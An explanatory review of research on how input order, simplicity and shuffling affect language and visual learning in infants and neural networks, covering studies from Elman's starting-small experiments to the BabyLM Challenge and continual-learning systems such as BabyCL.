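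The robots trained on recorded paths, which were static data, so the experiment tested the content of practice rather than its responsiveness to the learner. The results suggest that infants give themselves useful practice, but do not show that a learner benefits from choosing its own.

Infants' movements also affect what they learn from other people's speech. Smith explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *What Do Babies Have That Computers Don't?* that toddlers are much more likely to learn an object's name if a parent says it while the toddler is holding the object up in clear view. This learning depends on both the toddler, who controls the view, and the parent, who says the name.

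### Children who hear little speech addressed to them

If children needed a lot of speech tailored to them, those who heard little of it should learn to talk late. *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village* (Casillas, Brown and Levinson, 2020) tested this in a farming community in southern Mexico. Mothers there usually carry young infants on their backs while they work, and adults generally speak little to children who do not yet start conversations themselves.

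Casillas and colleagues recorded ten children under three for 9 to 11 hours each. Adults and other children spoke to the recorded child for an average of 3.6 minutes per hour. Most of this speech came from adults, and the amount did not increase with age. The researchers had expected it to increase and to come mostly from other children. Despite being spoken to so little, the children began to babble, say words and combine words at about the same ages as Western children.

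Casillas and colleagues also cite an estimate for the Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian lowlands. Tsimane children between six months and three years old hear at most about 4.8 minutes of child-directed speech per hour. Over 12 waking hours, that would be just under an hour a day, compared with about 43 minutes for the Tseltal children.

Children may make up for this by listening to other people's conversations. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* (2024) tested Tseltal infants by tracking where they looked when they heard a word. The infants understood common nouns and respectful terms that their community uses only to greet adults. They must have learned these respectful terms from speech addressed to someone else.

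Another possibility is that children learn from short periods of intense conversation. At the busiest times, the Tseltal children heard speech addressed to them at nearly four times the usual rate. A child with a low daily average could therefore still get plenty of responses during some periods.

Other children also provide speech that suits infants. *Beyond adult speech* (2026) points out that children's speech tends to be high-pitched and drawn out, like adults' speech to infants, and that preschoolers adjust how they speak to infants. But children's speech may be harder to understand. The review reports that later-born children may have smaller vocabularies than first-born children, although they learn certain words earlier. *Input to the Language Learning Infant* (2025) and *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* (2025) both note that most research on speech to children comes from Western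 cultures, where infants often talk one-to-one with adults.

### Does this mean that tuning is unnecessary?

The Tseltal findings show that children can reach the main early milestones without hearing much speech addressed to them, but such speech may still affect their development. Casillas and colleagues describe their measure of development as coarse, since it records when children begin using words, not how many they know. With only ten children, the study could also easily miss a modest delay.

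Casillas and colleagues review research in a Yucatec Mayan community, which found that children who heard more varied speech addressed to them at age two had larger vocabularies about a year later. DeSmith's *Global Secrets of Early Language Learning* describes a much broader study that used recordings of 1,001 children from six continents. Children who heard more adult talk produced more speech themselves, while their mothers' education made no detectable difference. Talkative children may also draw more speech from adults, so this correlation does not show which causes the other.

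Elmlinger, Goldstein and Casillas (2022), in *Immature vocalizations simplify the speech of Tseltal Mayan and US caregivers*, note that the 3.6 minutes per hour of speech directed to Tseltal children may be comparable to averages in the United States, although more of it comes from other children. If so, the similar milestones are less surprising.

Tseltal mothers also adjust their speech when their children make sounds. Elmlinger and colleagues compared what mothers said within two seconds of a child's vocalisation with what they said at other times. They used an hour of recordings from each of the ten Tseltal children and 15-minute play sessions with 30 American infants at 5 and 10 months. Tseltal mothers responded to about 21% of their children's vocalisations, and American parents to 41%. In both groups, these responses were shorter than the rest of the parents' speech to the child and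 more often consisted of a single word.

The American parents also used fewer different words in these responses, but this is weaker evidence of simplification. A smaller sample of speech usually contains fewer different words, and the parents made only 819 contingent utterances, compared with 5,019 others. The difference in length does not have this problem, but replies may tend to be short in any conversation, so parents may not be simplifying their speech for the child's benefit.

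*Vocal maturity predicts adult responsiveness in a Tseltal Mayan community* (Jin, Méndez Girón and colleagues, 2023) reports that Tseltal adults' responses also depend on how mature a child's vocalisations are. Tseltal children therefore do get some responses as they learn, but fewer. Testing whether responsiveness itself is necessary would require comparing children who hear similar amounts of speech but differ in how closely that speech follows what they do.

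## Is language learned better when the input starts simple?

Caregivers shorten their sentences for young children, but neural networks have gained little from simple early input. In 1993, a small network learned an artificial grammar only when its first sentences were simple or its early memory was short. In 1999, similar networks did as well or better with the full language from the start. Teams in the BabyLM Challenge have since tried many ways of ordering real text from easy to hard, without a consistent gain. Some orders derived from a model's own learning have helped, though apparently not because they put easy text first.

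### Can a poor memory help a learner?

In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that children learn languages better than adults partly because they take in and remember less at a time, an idea she called "less is more". She and Jacqueline Johnson had tested 46 Chinese and Korean speakers who had moved to the United States at different ages. Those who arrived by the age of seven knew English grammar as well as native speakers. Among those who arrived between then and puberty, later arrivals tended to score lower. Newport found a similar pattern among deaf adults who had started learning American Sign Language at different ages and had used it for decades.

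Newport based her explanation on the signers' mistakes. Late learners often used a complex sign as a fixed whole, even where part of it should have changed. Young children more often produced some parts and left out the rest. She suggested that adults store a whole form with its whole meaning and then struggle to analyse it, while children can store only pieces. Languages build words and sentences out of pieces, so this limitation happens to give children the right units.

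Retaining only part of the input could help a learner by reducing the number of pairings between form and meaning to consider. Suppose a word has three parts in its form and three in its meaning. A learner who stores everything can choose one or more parts of the form in 2³ − 1 = 7 ways, and parts of the meaning in 7 ways, which gives 49 possible pairings. A learner who retains one part of each has only one possible pairing. That pairing will often be wrong, but over many words the correct pairings should recur more often than the accidental ones.

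Other things besides memory change with age. An adult immigrant already has a first language and may use the new one in fewer settings, so these studies could not show that limited memory was the cause. A computer simulation could at least test whether limited memory can help a learner acquire language.

### Elman's network

The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman ran such a simulation in 1993. He trained a recurrent network to predict the next word of a sentence. After each word, it keeps a copy of the activity in its hidden layer and uses that copy as an extra input alongside the next word. In simplified form,

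hₜ = f(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the current word, hₜ is the hidden activity, W and U are weights, and f keeps each value between 0 and 1. The term hₜ₋₁ is the network's only memory of the sentence so far.

Elman's artificial language had about two dozen words. Verbs had to agree with their subjects. Some verbs needed an object, some could not take one, and some allowed either. Sentences could also contain relative clauses, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats". To predict "feed" and not "feeds", the network had to retain the information that "boys" was plural, although the singular "Mary" came in between.

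With the full mixture of sentences from the start, the network failed to master the grammar, even on its training sentences. Elman then tried two changes:

1. **Staged sentences.** The network began with simple sentences only. Elman then raised the share of sentences with relative clauses by a quarter at a time.
2. **Growing memory.** The network received the full mixture throughout, but at first Elman wiped its memory after every three or four words. He lengthened this interval in stages and finally stopped wiping it.

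Both versions learned the grammar, although the one with a growing memory needed a much longer first stage. While its memory was short, it could learn only from short sentences and short stretches of long ones, so the memory limit filtered its input. The growing memory imitated maturation, while the staged sentences in the other version were a fixed curriculum.

Elman argued that a network is most flexible early in training and can settle on a bad solution. It learns from simple sentences to separate nouns from verbs and singular from plural, and these distinctions then narrow the search when it is trained on complex sentences.

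### Why did Rohde and Plaut find the opposite?

In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut trained the same kind of network on similar languages. Networks that received the full language from the beginning did as well as those that started with simple sentences, and usually better. Limiting the network's memory early in training did not help either.

One difference was that Rohde and Plaut's grammar restricted which nouns could go with which verbs, based on meaning, as real languages do. The more restrictions they added, the larger the advantage of starting with the full language. In Elman's language, the words inside a relative clause gave few hints about the subject outside it. But if only dogs bark and dogs often chase cats, then in "the dog who chases cats barks" the clause helps the network keep track of the dog. A network trained only on simple sentences at first gets no practice at this.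 It may even learn to stop tracking the subject once a verb arrives, and then have to unlearn that.

The restrictions cannot be the whole explanation, because training on the full language also worked without them. Rohde and Plaut also pointed to the starting weights, which were very close to zero in Elman's network. Weights that small make the hidden units respond almost identically to every word, which leaves gradient descent little signal to learn from. Rohde and Plaut's networks also had trouble with the full language when they started from such small weights, and larger starting weights removed the problem. As in Sheybani and colleagues' experiment with infant video, simple early input seems mainly to have helped a network that was having trouble beginning to learn.

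Rohde and Plaut also noted that recurrent networks learn links between neighbouring words before links across a clause, whatever order the sentences come in. Such networks therefore learn simpler patterns first even when no teacher simplifies their input.

### The BabyLM Challenge

Experiments on artificial languages with a tiny vocabulary don't show what happens with real text. Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has provided a common test, in which entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track or 10 million in the Strict-Small track. The BabyLM website compares this with Chinchilla, a large model from 2022 trained on 1.4 trillion words, more than 10,000 for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

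The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge supply a collection of text that entrants may replace with their own. The larger version includes 29 million words from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). The rest is children's stories, film subtitles, simple encyclopedia articles and conversations between adults.

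The first two rounds of the BabyLM challenge allowed any number of passes through the text. Since 2025, a model may train on at most 100 million words in Strict-Small and a billion in the other tracks. Repeated words count towards the limit, which usually allows ten passes. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain that children do not hear the same input hundreds of times, and that unlimited passes favoured teams with more computers.

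The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model scores a point when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing earns 50%. Other tests cover general knowledge, reading comprehension and, since 2025, how closely a model's behaviour matches people's.

### What each round found about order

*CLIMB* (Diehl Martinez, Goriely and McGovern, 2023) was the most thorough test of starting small in the first round. It tried three kinds of curriculum on 10 million words. In the first, the model could at first recognise only 10% of its vocabulary, and an "unknown" marker replaced all the other words. This is close to Newport's idea, because it limits what the learner can take in. The second sorted the text by difficulty, for example with speech before writing. The third let the model predict a word's class, such as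 noun or verb, as well as the exact word.

None of these consistently beat ordinary training, though some gave marginal gains on particular tests. Choosing a good size for the model and its vocabulary helped more. The organisers drew a similar conclusion from the whole round. Wilcox (2025) reports that models could learn robust grammatical patterns from a human-sized amount of text, but not yet through methods that resemble human learning.

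*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that entrants again got no consistent gain from ordering text by hand-made measures of difficulty. In the third challenge, curriculum learning was still the most popular approach, but Charpentier and colleagues found that the best entries changed the model's design or its training task instead.

One of the 2025 winners did adapt its training to the model, but without sorting the text. Many language models learn by filling in hidden words, which entrants usually choose at random. Edman and Fraser's *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025) instead hides words more often if the model currently predicts them poorly. Their entry scored 58.3 on the language tests in the Strict-Small track, compared with 57.3 for the best baseline. This small lead came from training more on words that were still hard for the model, which is nearly the reverse of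 starting simple.

The leading 2026 entries also relied on changes other than an easy start. On 8 September, the highest overall score in Strict-Small was 42.25, and the best entry from another team scored 41.80. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qiushi Engine, an AI system that ran the research, produced the top model. The last stage of the model's training hid more of the nearby clues to a missing word, so the model had to use information from further away. In the new multilingual track, the model described in *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) ranked first when it was submitted. Edman and Fraser changed the content of the data by having a large language model summarise and translate it, and they also changed their model's size and how it splits up text.

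The multilingual track also produced a direct test of order, though it varied the order of languages rather than difficulty. In *Language Exposure Matters*, Hwang, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained models on English, Dutch and Chinese. Some models received all three languages shuffled together, while others started with one language and then moved to an equal mixture. The shuffled models did better in all 15 comparisons, in each of which both models saw every text the same number of times.

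The gap was widest for some of the most lopsided mixtures. With 80% English, 10% Dutch and 10% Chinese, the shuffled version's average score was 3.29 points higher. Its Dutch score was 46.6, compared with 40.8 for the model that started with English alone. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the first stage made the model specialise in one language and that the second did not fully undo this. They ran each setting only once, but the shuffled version scored higher in all 15 comparisons, which is unlikely to be luck.

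### An order taken from the model's own learning

People and models may find different texts hard. For example, a short sentence that is easy for a child may be unusual for a network. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses one model to set the order of the training texts for a second model.

They trained the first model on shuffled text and saved a copy after each of its ten passes. For each copy, they measured how far training on one text would help with all the others. They did this by comparing gradients, which show how the weights should change to lower the loss. If two texts call for similar changes, learning from one helps with the other. The influence of text z on pass t is

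φₜ(z) = g(z) · ḡ,

where g(z) is the gradient for that text, scaled to a length of 1, ḡ is the average of these gradients over the whole collection, and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results.

Suppose a model has two weights and three texts. The first two texts each have the gradient (1, 0) and the third has (0, 1), so the average is (⅔, ⅓). The first two texts each have an influence of ⅔, and the third has an influence of ⅓. Typical texts therefore have more influence than unusual ones.

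The researchers then sorted the texts by influence and trained a new model from scratch in that order. This curriculum is still fixed, although it reflects how the first model learned.

The study compared 14 orders of training text on three collections of 10 million words, using RoBERTa models, which fill in hidden words, and Llama models, which predict the next word. The table shows average accuracy for random order and for one of the influence orders. That order ran from low to high influence within each pass and gave extra weight to texts that stayed influential.

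| Collection | RoBERTa: random, influence | Llama: random, influence |
|---|---|---|
| BabyLM text | 46.6%, 55.3% | 54.1%, 55.4% |
| Equal words from each level of difficulty | 51.2%, 59.2% | 53.6%, 56.6% |
| The same, in texts of equal length | 49.2%, 53.2% | 52.3%, 52.7% |

The influence order won all six comparisons, but an easy start does not seem to be the reason. The order ran roughly from hard to easy, because the high-influence texts, which came last, tended to be easier by two standard measures. Reversing the order made no consistent difference, and for Llama on the BabyLM text, the reversed order did even better, at 58.4%. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that sorting helps by putting similar texts into the same batch.

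The largest gains also call for caution, because each figure comes from a single training run. With RoBERTa on the BabyLM text, all 13 alternatives beat random order, including some that ran in opposite directions, so the random-order run may have gone badly. A hand-made order that started with speech addressed to children and ended with books gained 11.8 points there, more than the influence order in the table. With Llama, the same kind of hand-made order gained 1.1 points on the BabyLM text and lost 1.4 on the second collection.

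The influence orders that worked went through the whole collection on every pass. Schoenegger and colleagues also tried moving gradually from one level of influence to another over all of training, without returning to the early texts. This is more like childhood, but it lowered Llama's accuracy by 3.1 to 5.0 points.

These results may also explain why reviewers disagree about such methods. Schoenegger and colleagues compared each model with a copy trained in random order, whereas the competition's baselines include GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, which has a different design. A training order can improve a weaker model considerably and still leave it behind GPT-BERT.

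### Is speech to children good training data?

In 2021 Philip Huebner and colleagues trained BabyBERTa, a small version of RoBERTa, on 5 million words of speech to children aged one to six. BabyBERTa did about as well as the standard RoBERTa on a grammar test that used only words common in such speech, though RoBERTa had about 15 times as many parameters and was trained on about 6,000 times as many words. The result suggested that speech to children might be unusually good material for learning grammar.

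Later comparisons with other text gave little support to this. In 2024, Steven Feng, Noah Goodman and Michael Frank trained two types of model on 29 million words of child-directed speech, and others on the same amount of subtitles, Wikipedia, the BabyLM mixture, or conversations written by a language model. The models trained on child-directed speech did not perform best.

Feng and colleagues also found that ordering the conversations by the child's age, from youngest to oldest, made little difference compared with the reverse order or a random one. Shuffling the sentences within each conversation did affect the results. Sentence order carries information that the order of whole conversations does not, because a model can use one sentence to predict the next.

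In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to English, French and German. In most cases, models trained on Wikipedia did better on grammar than models trained on speech to children. Because models judge sentences more easily when the words are common in their training data, the researchers built a new test that controlled for word frequency, and training on speech to children still gave no advantage.

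On each pass, one of Schoenegger and colleagues' methods dropped the half of the texts with the least influence. This left Llama training on more than 90% child-directed speech, and its accuracy was almost the same as with the full mixture.

Speech to children may help with things other than grammar, such as word meanings. But *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) reports that the apparent advantage of this speech for learning verbs may come from spoken language in general.

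None of these experiments gave a model what a child gets from a caregiver. A transcript leaves out the pitch of the voice, the pauses and the object in the child's hand. It is also static, like head-camera footage, and the parent adapted the speech to one particular child, not to the model.

### Models that talk to a teacher

The 2025 round of BabyLM included a track in which a student model could learn from the responses of a larger language model, such as Llama with 8 billion parameters. The larger model could correct the student, grade it or write new text for it, but the student could not have access to the larger model's weights or probabilities. The student could read up to 100 million words and write up to 100 million of its own.

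In each of the 20 rounds of the organisers' baseline, the student, a small GPT-2 model, read the first half of a passage and wrote a continuation. The teacher then revised the continuation to improve its grammar, coherence and relevance. The student trained on the corrected passage and afterwards learned to prefer the teacher's version to its own. This curriculum is adaptive because the text the student learns from depends on what it has just written.

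The winning entry, BLM, used rewards instead of corrections. The student continued a story, and the teacher graded the result for coherence, readability and creativity. Charpentier and colleagues report these scores, with models trained only on text for comparison:

| Model | Training | Language tests | Likeness to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Text only | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| GPT-2 baseline with a teacher | Corrections | 54.1 | 20.4 |
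| BLM | Grades for stories | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| GPT-BERT, best version on language tests | Text only | 63.0 | 18.5 |

The first two rows give the most useful comparison, because the student models had the same design. Corrections made the model's behaviour slightly more like people's but did not improve its language. No entry in the interaction track outperformed the models in the Strict track, and in 2026 the organisers merged the two tracks, partly because few teams had entered.

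Other attempts had mixed results. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a model trained only on dialogue. It did poorly on most standard tests but was good at choosing the right continuation of a conversation. Reinforcement learning did not reliably improve the model. Charpentier and colleagues also gave an award to a project in which a teacher's demonstrations made a small model's replies more grammatical and better connected.

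Unlike a babbling infant, most students in these experiments had already learned from text before the teacher graded or corrected them. The teacher had also trained on far more text than the student, so its corrections passed on some of what it had learned, in addition to providing well-timed feedback. Training another student on one student's corrected passages would help show how much it matters that corrections respond to a student's own writing.

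### How far the models are from children

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, September 2026) compared the main BabyLM models with related work. The best score on BLiMP was 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual people score about 90%. The paper cites evidence that by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do.

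The proportion of child-directed speech had no consistent effect. GPT-2 models scored the same on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, whether they were trained on 4.3 million words from CHILDES or from Wikipedia. In another study, models trained on a mixture rich in speech did better than those trained on Wikipedia. GPT-BERT won the 2024 BabyLM Challenge with only about 10% child-directed speech in its training data, and Edman and Fraser's 2025 winner used none.

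Bazin and colleagues offer two explanations. Speech to children may contain as much information about grammar as adult text, but children and models generalize from it differently. Alternatively, children may respond to something that the models cannot detect, such as whether the speaker is their own caregiver.

The models did worst on rarer structures, which linguists often use to argue that children must have some inborn knowledge of grammar. GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these structures. It scored barely above chance on forming questions, and changing the mix of text or training on 50 million words made little difference.

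## Why are machines trained on shuffled data?

Shuffling gives each small batch of training examples roughly the same mixture as the whole collection, so each update improves the network on the whole task, not only the latest part. A network that trains on one task after another tends to overwrite what it learned first. People have this problem less, and adults in one experiment learned two rules better by practising them one at a time. A network can learn from a child's video in its original order if it stores and reuses old examples, but so far not as well as from shuffled video.

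### What a random batch estimates

The loss over a collection of N examples is the average of the losses on the individual examples:

L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w).

To find the slope of L exactly, the training algorithm would have to go through the whole collection before every step. It uses a batch instead. If the batch is a random sample, its average slope g satisfies

E[g] = ∇L(w),

which means that g is correct on average. Any single batch is somewhat off, but different batches are off in different directions, so the errors tend to cancel over many steps.

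When the examples are sorted by category, a batch no longer represents the whole dataset. Halfway through a thousand pictures of cats, the quickest way to lower the loss is to answer "cat" to everything, which doesn't help the model tell cats from anything else.

Video has a further problem, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If the slopes for single examples have variance σ², and any two in a batch of b examples have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

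σ²[1 + (b − 1)ρ] ÷ b.

The average of 100 unrelated frames, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ²/100. If the correlation between frames is 0.9, the variance of the average is 0.90σ², so the batch is hardly more informative than one frame.

Engineers do not shuffle everything, because order can carry information. A language model needs the words of a sentence in sequence, so developers shuffle longer passages but keep the words within each passage in order.

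### How new learning overwrites old

In the earlier case with two weights, each training example changed only one weight, so training on one example could not worsen the output on the other. Real networks use the same weights for many tasks. Suppose a network has weights a and b, both starting at 0. Its output is a + b in task A and a alone in task B, and the correct output is 1 in both. The weights a = 1 and b = 0 solve both tasks.

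Training on task A changes both weights equally, because both affect the output. Training on task B changes only weight a. The table shows what happens if the network masters one task before moving to the other.

| After training on | a | b | Output in task A | Output in task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Task A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Task B | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Task A again | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
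| Task B again | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

Training on task B makes the model worse at task A, and the damage can't be seen in examples from task B. Returning to task A reduces the error left in it by half each round, from 0.5 to 0.25 and then 0.125. If every batch contains both tasks, the average slope is zero only when both outputs are correct, so training settles on a = 1 and b = 0.

In a large network, this overwriting can amount to catastrophic forgetting. Jang and Tong's object network, for example, lost nearly all its ability to recognise heavily blurred pictures. Replay counters this by storing past examples and mixing them into later batches. The brain may do something similar. The review *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2023) describes a theory that people learn from an ordered world by mentally shuffling their experiences.

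### When people learn better from blocks

In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) gave people and neural networks the same two tasks in different orders. About 200 adults played a game in which they decided whether to plant a tree in one of two gardens. Whether a tree would grow depended on its leafiness in one garden and its branchiness in the other. The players had to work out these rules from the points they won and lost.

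Every player had 200 training trials in each garden. One group did all 200 in one garden and then all 200 in the other. Other groups switched every 20 trials, every two trials or at random. The test used new trees, switched gardens at random and gave no feedback.

The group with the longest blocks did best overall. It beat the random group by a moderate margin (d = 0.47) and the group that switched every two trials by a larger one (d = 0.80). It also did better on trials just after the garden changed, although its members had switched only once in training. All groups had the same number of trials in each garden, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of order.

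The players' mistakes suggest a reason. Those who trained in random order tended to blend the two rules into one boundary based partly on leafiness and partly on branchiness, and to use it in both gardens. Long blocks helped players keep the rules apart.

The researchers then trained convolutional networks on pictures of the trees in the gardens. With mixed training, the networks soon did about as well as the task allowed, but with blocked training their accuracy fell to chance after each switch. After blocked training, activity in their deeper layers reflected only the latest rule.

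Part of this difference may come from what the adults already knew. Before a second version of the experiment, players arranged pictures of trees by similarity. Those who tended to sort them by leafiness and branchiness gained more from long blocks. Flesch and colleagues gave a network similar prior knowledge by using another network that had learned, without labels, to compress each picture into two numbers. This reduced the forgetting but did not eliminate it.

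Training in blocks does not always help people. When the correct rules combined leafiness and branchiness in ways that were hard to put into words, accuracy was similar on all the schedules. Players with long blocks still separated the rules better, but made more random errors. The 2023 review cites evidence that mixed practice helps people learn sports, foreign languages and the styles of painters. It also reports that pigeons struggle to learn "same" and "different" from random examples but succeed when the training set starts small and grows.

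### Do people forget in the same way?

People can also overwrite old learning, especially when a new task resembles an old one. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) taught about 300 people where six plants grew on a circular planet in summer and winter. A fixed angle, such as 120° clockwise, separated each plant's two locations. The participants then learned six new plants, for which the angle was the same or differed by 30° or 180°. Finally, the researchers tested them on the first plants again.

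The new plants were easier to learn when their angle was similar to the old one, but the similarity caused more confusion afterwards. People were more likely to apply the new angle to the old plants when the two angles differed by 30° than when they differed by 180° (d = 0.53). The pattern was stronger in networks, which used the new angle for the old plants after a 30° change but returned to the old angle without interference after a 180° change.

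The networks reused the same internal representation for similar tasks and built separate ones for very different tasks. Some people carried a rule over to the new plants, learned faster and then suffered more interference, while others kept the tasks separate and were slower to benefit from what they already knew.

These results make the difference between people and machines less absolute than Flesch and colleagues' experiment suggests. Both experiments tested adults, so neither shows how infants cope with changing experience.

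### One child's recordings, shuffled and repeated

SAYCam's recordings from a single child allow a closer comparison between shuffled and ordered training. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used 61 hours of video recorded when the child was 6 to 25 months old. They paired about 600,000 frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances and trained a network called CVCL to match them.

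CVCL turns each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists similar when the frame and utterance occurred together, and dissimilar when they did not. For frame i in a batch, a loss of this kind is

ℓᵢ = −log[exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)],

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between frame i and utterance j, and τ controls how strongly the loss depends on the closest matches. A second loss does the same in the other direction, from utterances to frames.

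Shuffling is particularly useful here. In a random batch, the other utterances mostly come from different situations, so they are good examples of what does not fit the frame. In a batch from one minute of play with a ball, many may be about the same ball, and the loss would push the right words away from the frame.

To test CVCL, the researchers gave it a word and four frames from the child's video. It chose the right frame 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a similar network trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7%. When the researchers trained CVCL on frames paired with the wrong utterances, accuracy fell to 26.7%, so the original network must have learned from what the child saw and heard together.

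On pictures of single objects against a white background, CVCL scored 34.7% and CLIP scored 99.4%. CVCL learned some words from the child's recordings, but it did not generalise well to pictures unlike the child's surroundings.

### What did Bowers object to?

Vong and colleagues acknowledged that CVCL went through its data repeatedly, whereas children learn from a continuous stream. Bowers (2025) argued in *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks* that differences in training environment and resources undermine conclusions about children. He held that a model's success on a child's recordings does not show that children can learn language without inborn knowledge of it. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of passes through the data, which reached 400 for CVCL, as one of these differences.

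Bowers also raises objections that would apply even to a network that learned from one pass through its data. Children can create a well-structured language after hearing only a degraded one, and he argues that networks cannot. He also points out that networks can learn languages no human could acquire, and that they do so about as easily as they learn real ones.

### One pass in the order of the child's life

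Jiang and colleagues tested whether repeated, shuffled passes were necessary. Their system, BabyCL, goes through the same child's recordings once, in chronological order. It uses 221 hours of video, including long stretches without transcribed speech.

BabyCL works in four steps:

1. **Divide the stream.** It groups similar neighbouring frames into events of about three minutes, without splitting an utterance between events.
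2. **Store the past.** One memory holds video and another holds pairs of frames and utterances. Each has a short-term part with room for the latest 10% of the stream and a long-term part with room for another 50%.
3. **Mix old and new.** A quarter of each batch comes from short-term memory and the rest from long-term memory.
4. **Learn in three ways.** The network matches altered copies of the same frame, identifies which event a frame came from, and matches frames with utterances.

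The long-term memory keeps a random sample of the items it has received. Once the number of items received, n, exceeds the memory's capacity, M, each item has an M/n chance of still being stored. Replaying the stored items therefore restores much of the mixing that chronological order removes.

The researchers used the same four-picture test as Vong and colleagues and compared BabyCL with versions of CVCL:

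| Training | Average correct |
|---|---|
| CVCL, shuffled, 400 passes | 57.3% |
| CVCL, one chronological pass, simplest version | 27.5% |
| CVCL, one chronological pass with more replay | 36.4% |
| BabyCL, four updates per addition to memory | 41.1% |
| BabyCL, eight updates per addition to memory | 43.4% |

The simplest single pass barely beat guessing. BabyCL recovered about half of the gap between that result and shuffled training. It came closer on a separate test of judging whether a frame matched a phrase such as "wash cup" or "fill cup". Guessing would give 50% on this test, BabyCL scored 61.0%, and shuffled CVCL scored 63.1%.

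### How far does this answer the objection?

BabyCL shows that a network can learn some words without going through the whole collection hundreds of times. The system went through the stream only once, but it could store up to 60% of it and revisited items several times. During the first half of the recordings, its memory had room for everything it had received so far.

Cutting the video memory from 60% of the stream to 12% lowered the best score from 45.0% to 38.5%, one point above the best score for CVCL with more replay. A child presumably cannot store thousands of exact frames, so a system with a much smaller or less precise memory would be a stronger reply to Bowers.

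The comparison also does not isolate the effect of order, because shuffled CVCL had far more training. Isolating it would require a single shuffled pass with the same number of updates, and that test is missing. Aw and colleagues' network learned about as well from one pass in order of age as from shuffled training, which suggests that the learning method matters too.

Event segmentation also cannot be credited with all of BabyCL's advantage over CVCL with more replay, because BabyCL had two extra ways of learning from video without speech. The study is also unclear about replay and pretraining. Jiang and colleagues describe the simplest single pass as having no replay, but in their appendix they describe it as drawing one batch from memory after each addition. They also describe BabyCL as learning from scratch, but mention pretrained image networks in the appendix. If BabyCL started from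 one of those, some of its visual ability came from earlier training rather than the single pass.

### Networks that stop learning

Replay protects old learning, but a network that trains for a very long time can also lose its ability to learn anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training a network on a long series of simple tasks. Each task was to tell apart two new kinds of picture, such as cats and houses.

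On the early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a network with no hidden layers, and sometimes did worse. The tasks had not become harder. Forgetting earlier pairs cannot explain the decline either, because the researchers tested each network only on its current pair.

A second experiment separated the two problems more directly. A network started with five categories of pictures and was given five more at a time while still training on all the old ones. At first, its earlier learning gave it an advantage over a new network trained on the same categories. But by the time it had all 100, its accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's, so keeping the old data had not preserved its ability to learn.

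Inside the networks, many units had stopped responding or had become too similar to one another. In some experiments the weights also grew steadily. One remedy is L2 regularisation, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step:

w ← w − η∇L(w) − ηλw,

where λ sets the strength of the pull. Another method, Shrink and Perturb, also adds small random changes to the weights.

Dohare and colleagues' own remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally replaces a little-used unit with a fresh one. It tracks the usefulness u of each unit as

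u ← 0.99u + 0.01|h| Σₖ|wₖ|,

where h is the unit's output and the wₖ are its connections to the next layer. A unit that is nearly silent, or that the next layer nearly ignores, gets a low score. The replacement starts with outgoing weights of zero, so it does not disturb what the network already does. In the experiment with 100 categories, the algorithm replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates, and the loss of plasticity disappeared.

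In later research on the cause, *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues found that before a network fails on a new task, its loss surface becomes almost flat in many directions, leaving gradient descent little slope to follow. This suggests judging a remedy by whether it prevents this flattening, as well as by the size of the weights or the number of silent units.

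Loss of plasticity may never appear when a machine learns only a few tasks, so starting conditions and forgetting are more likely explanations for the effects of order in the experiments on infants' video and blurred images. Loss of plasticity matters more for a machine that is meant to keep learning for years.

### Is learning outsourced to engineers?

Most developers avoid these problems by ending training before people use the model. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) argues that this leaves the main work of learning to engineers, who collect and filter the data, choose the loss, decide when to switch from one kind of training to another, and build a new model when the old one no longer fits its surroundings. Children do the equivalent of much of this themselves.

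The proposed learner has three parts. System A learns by observation, for example by predicting what will happen next in a video. System B learns from the results of its actions. System M selects what the other two learn from and when, using signals such as uncertainty, prediction error and learning progress.

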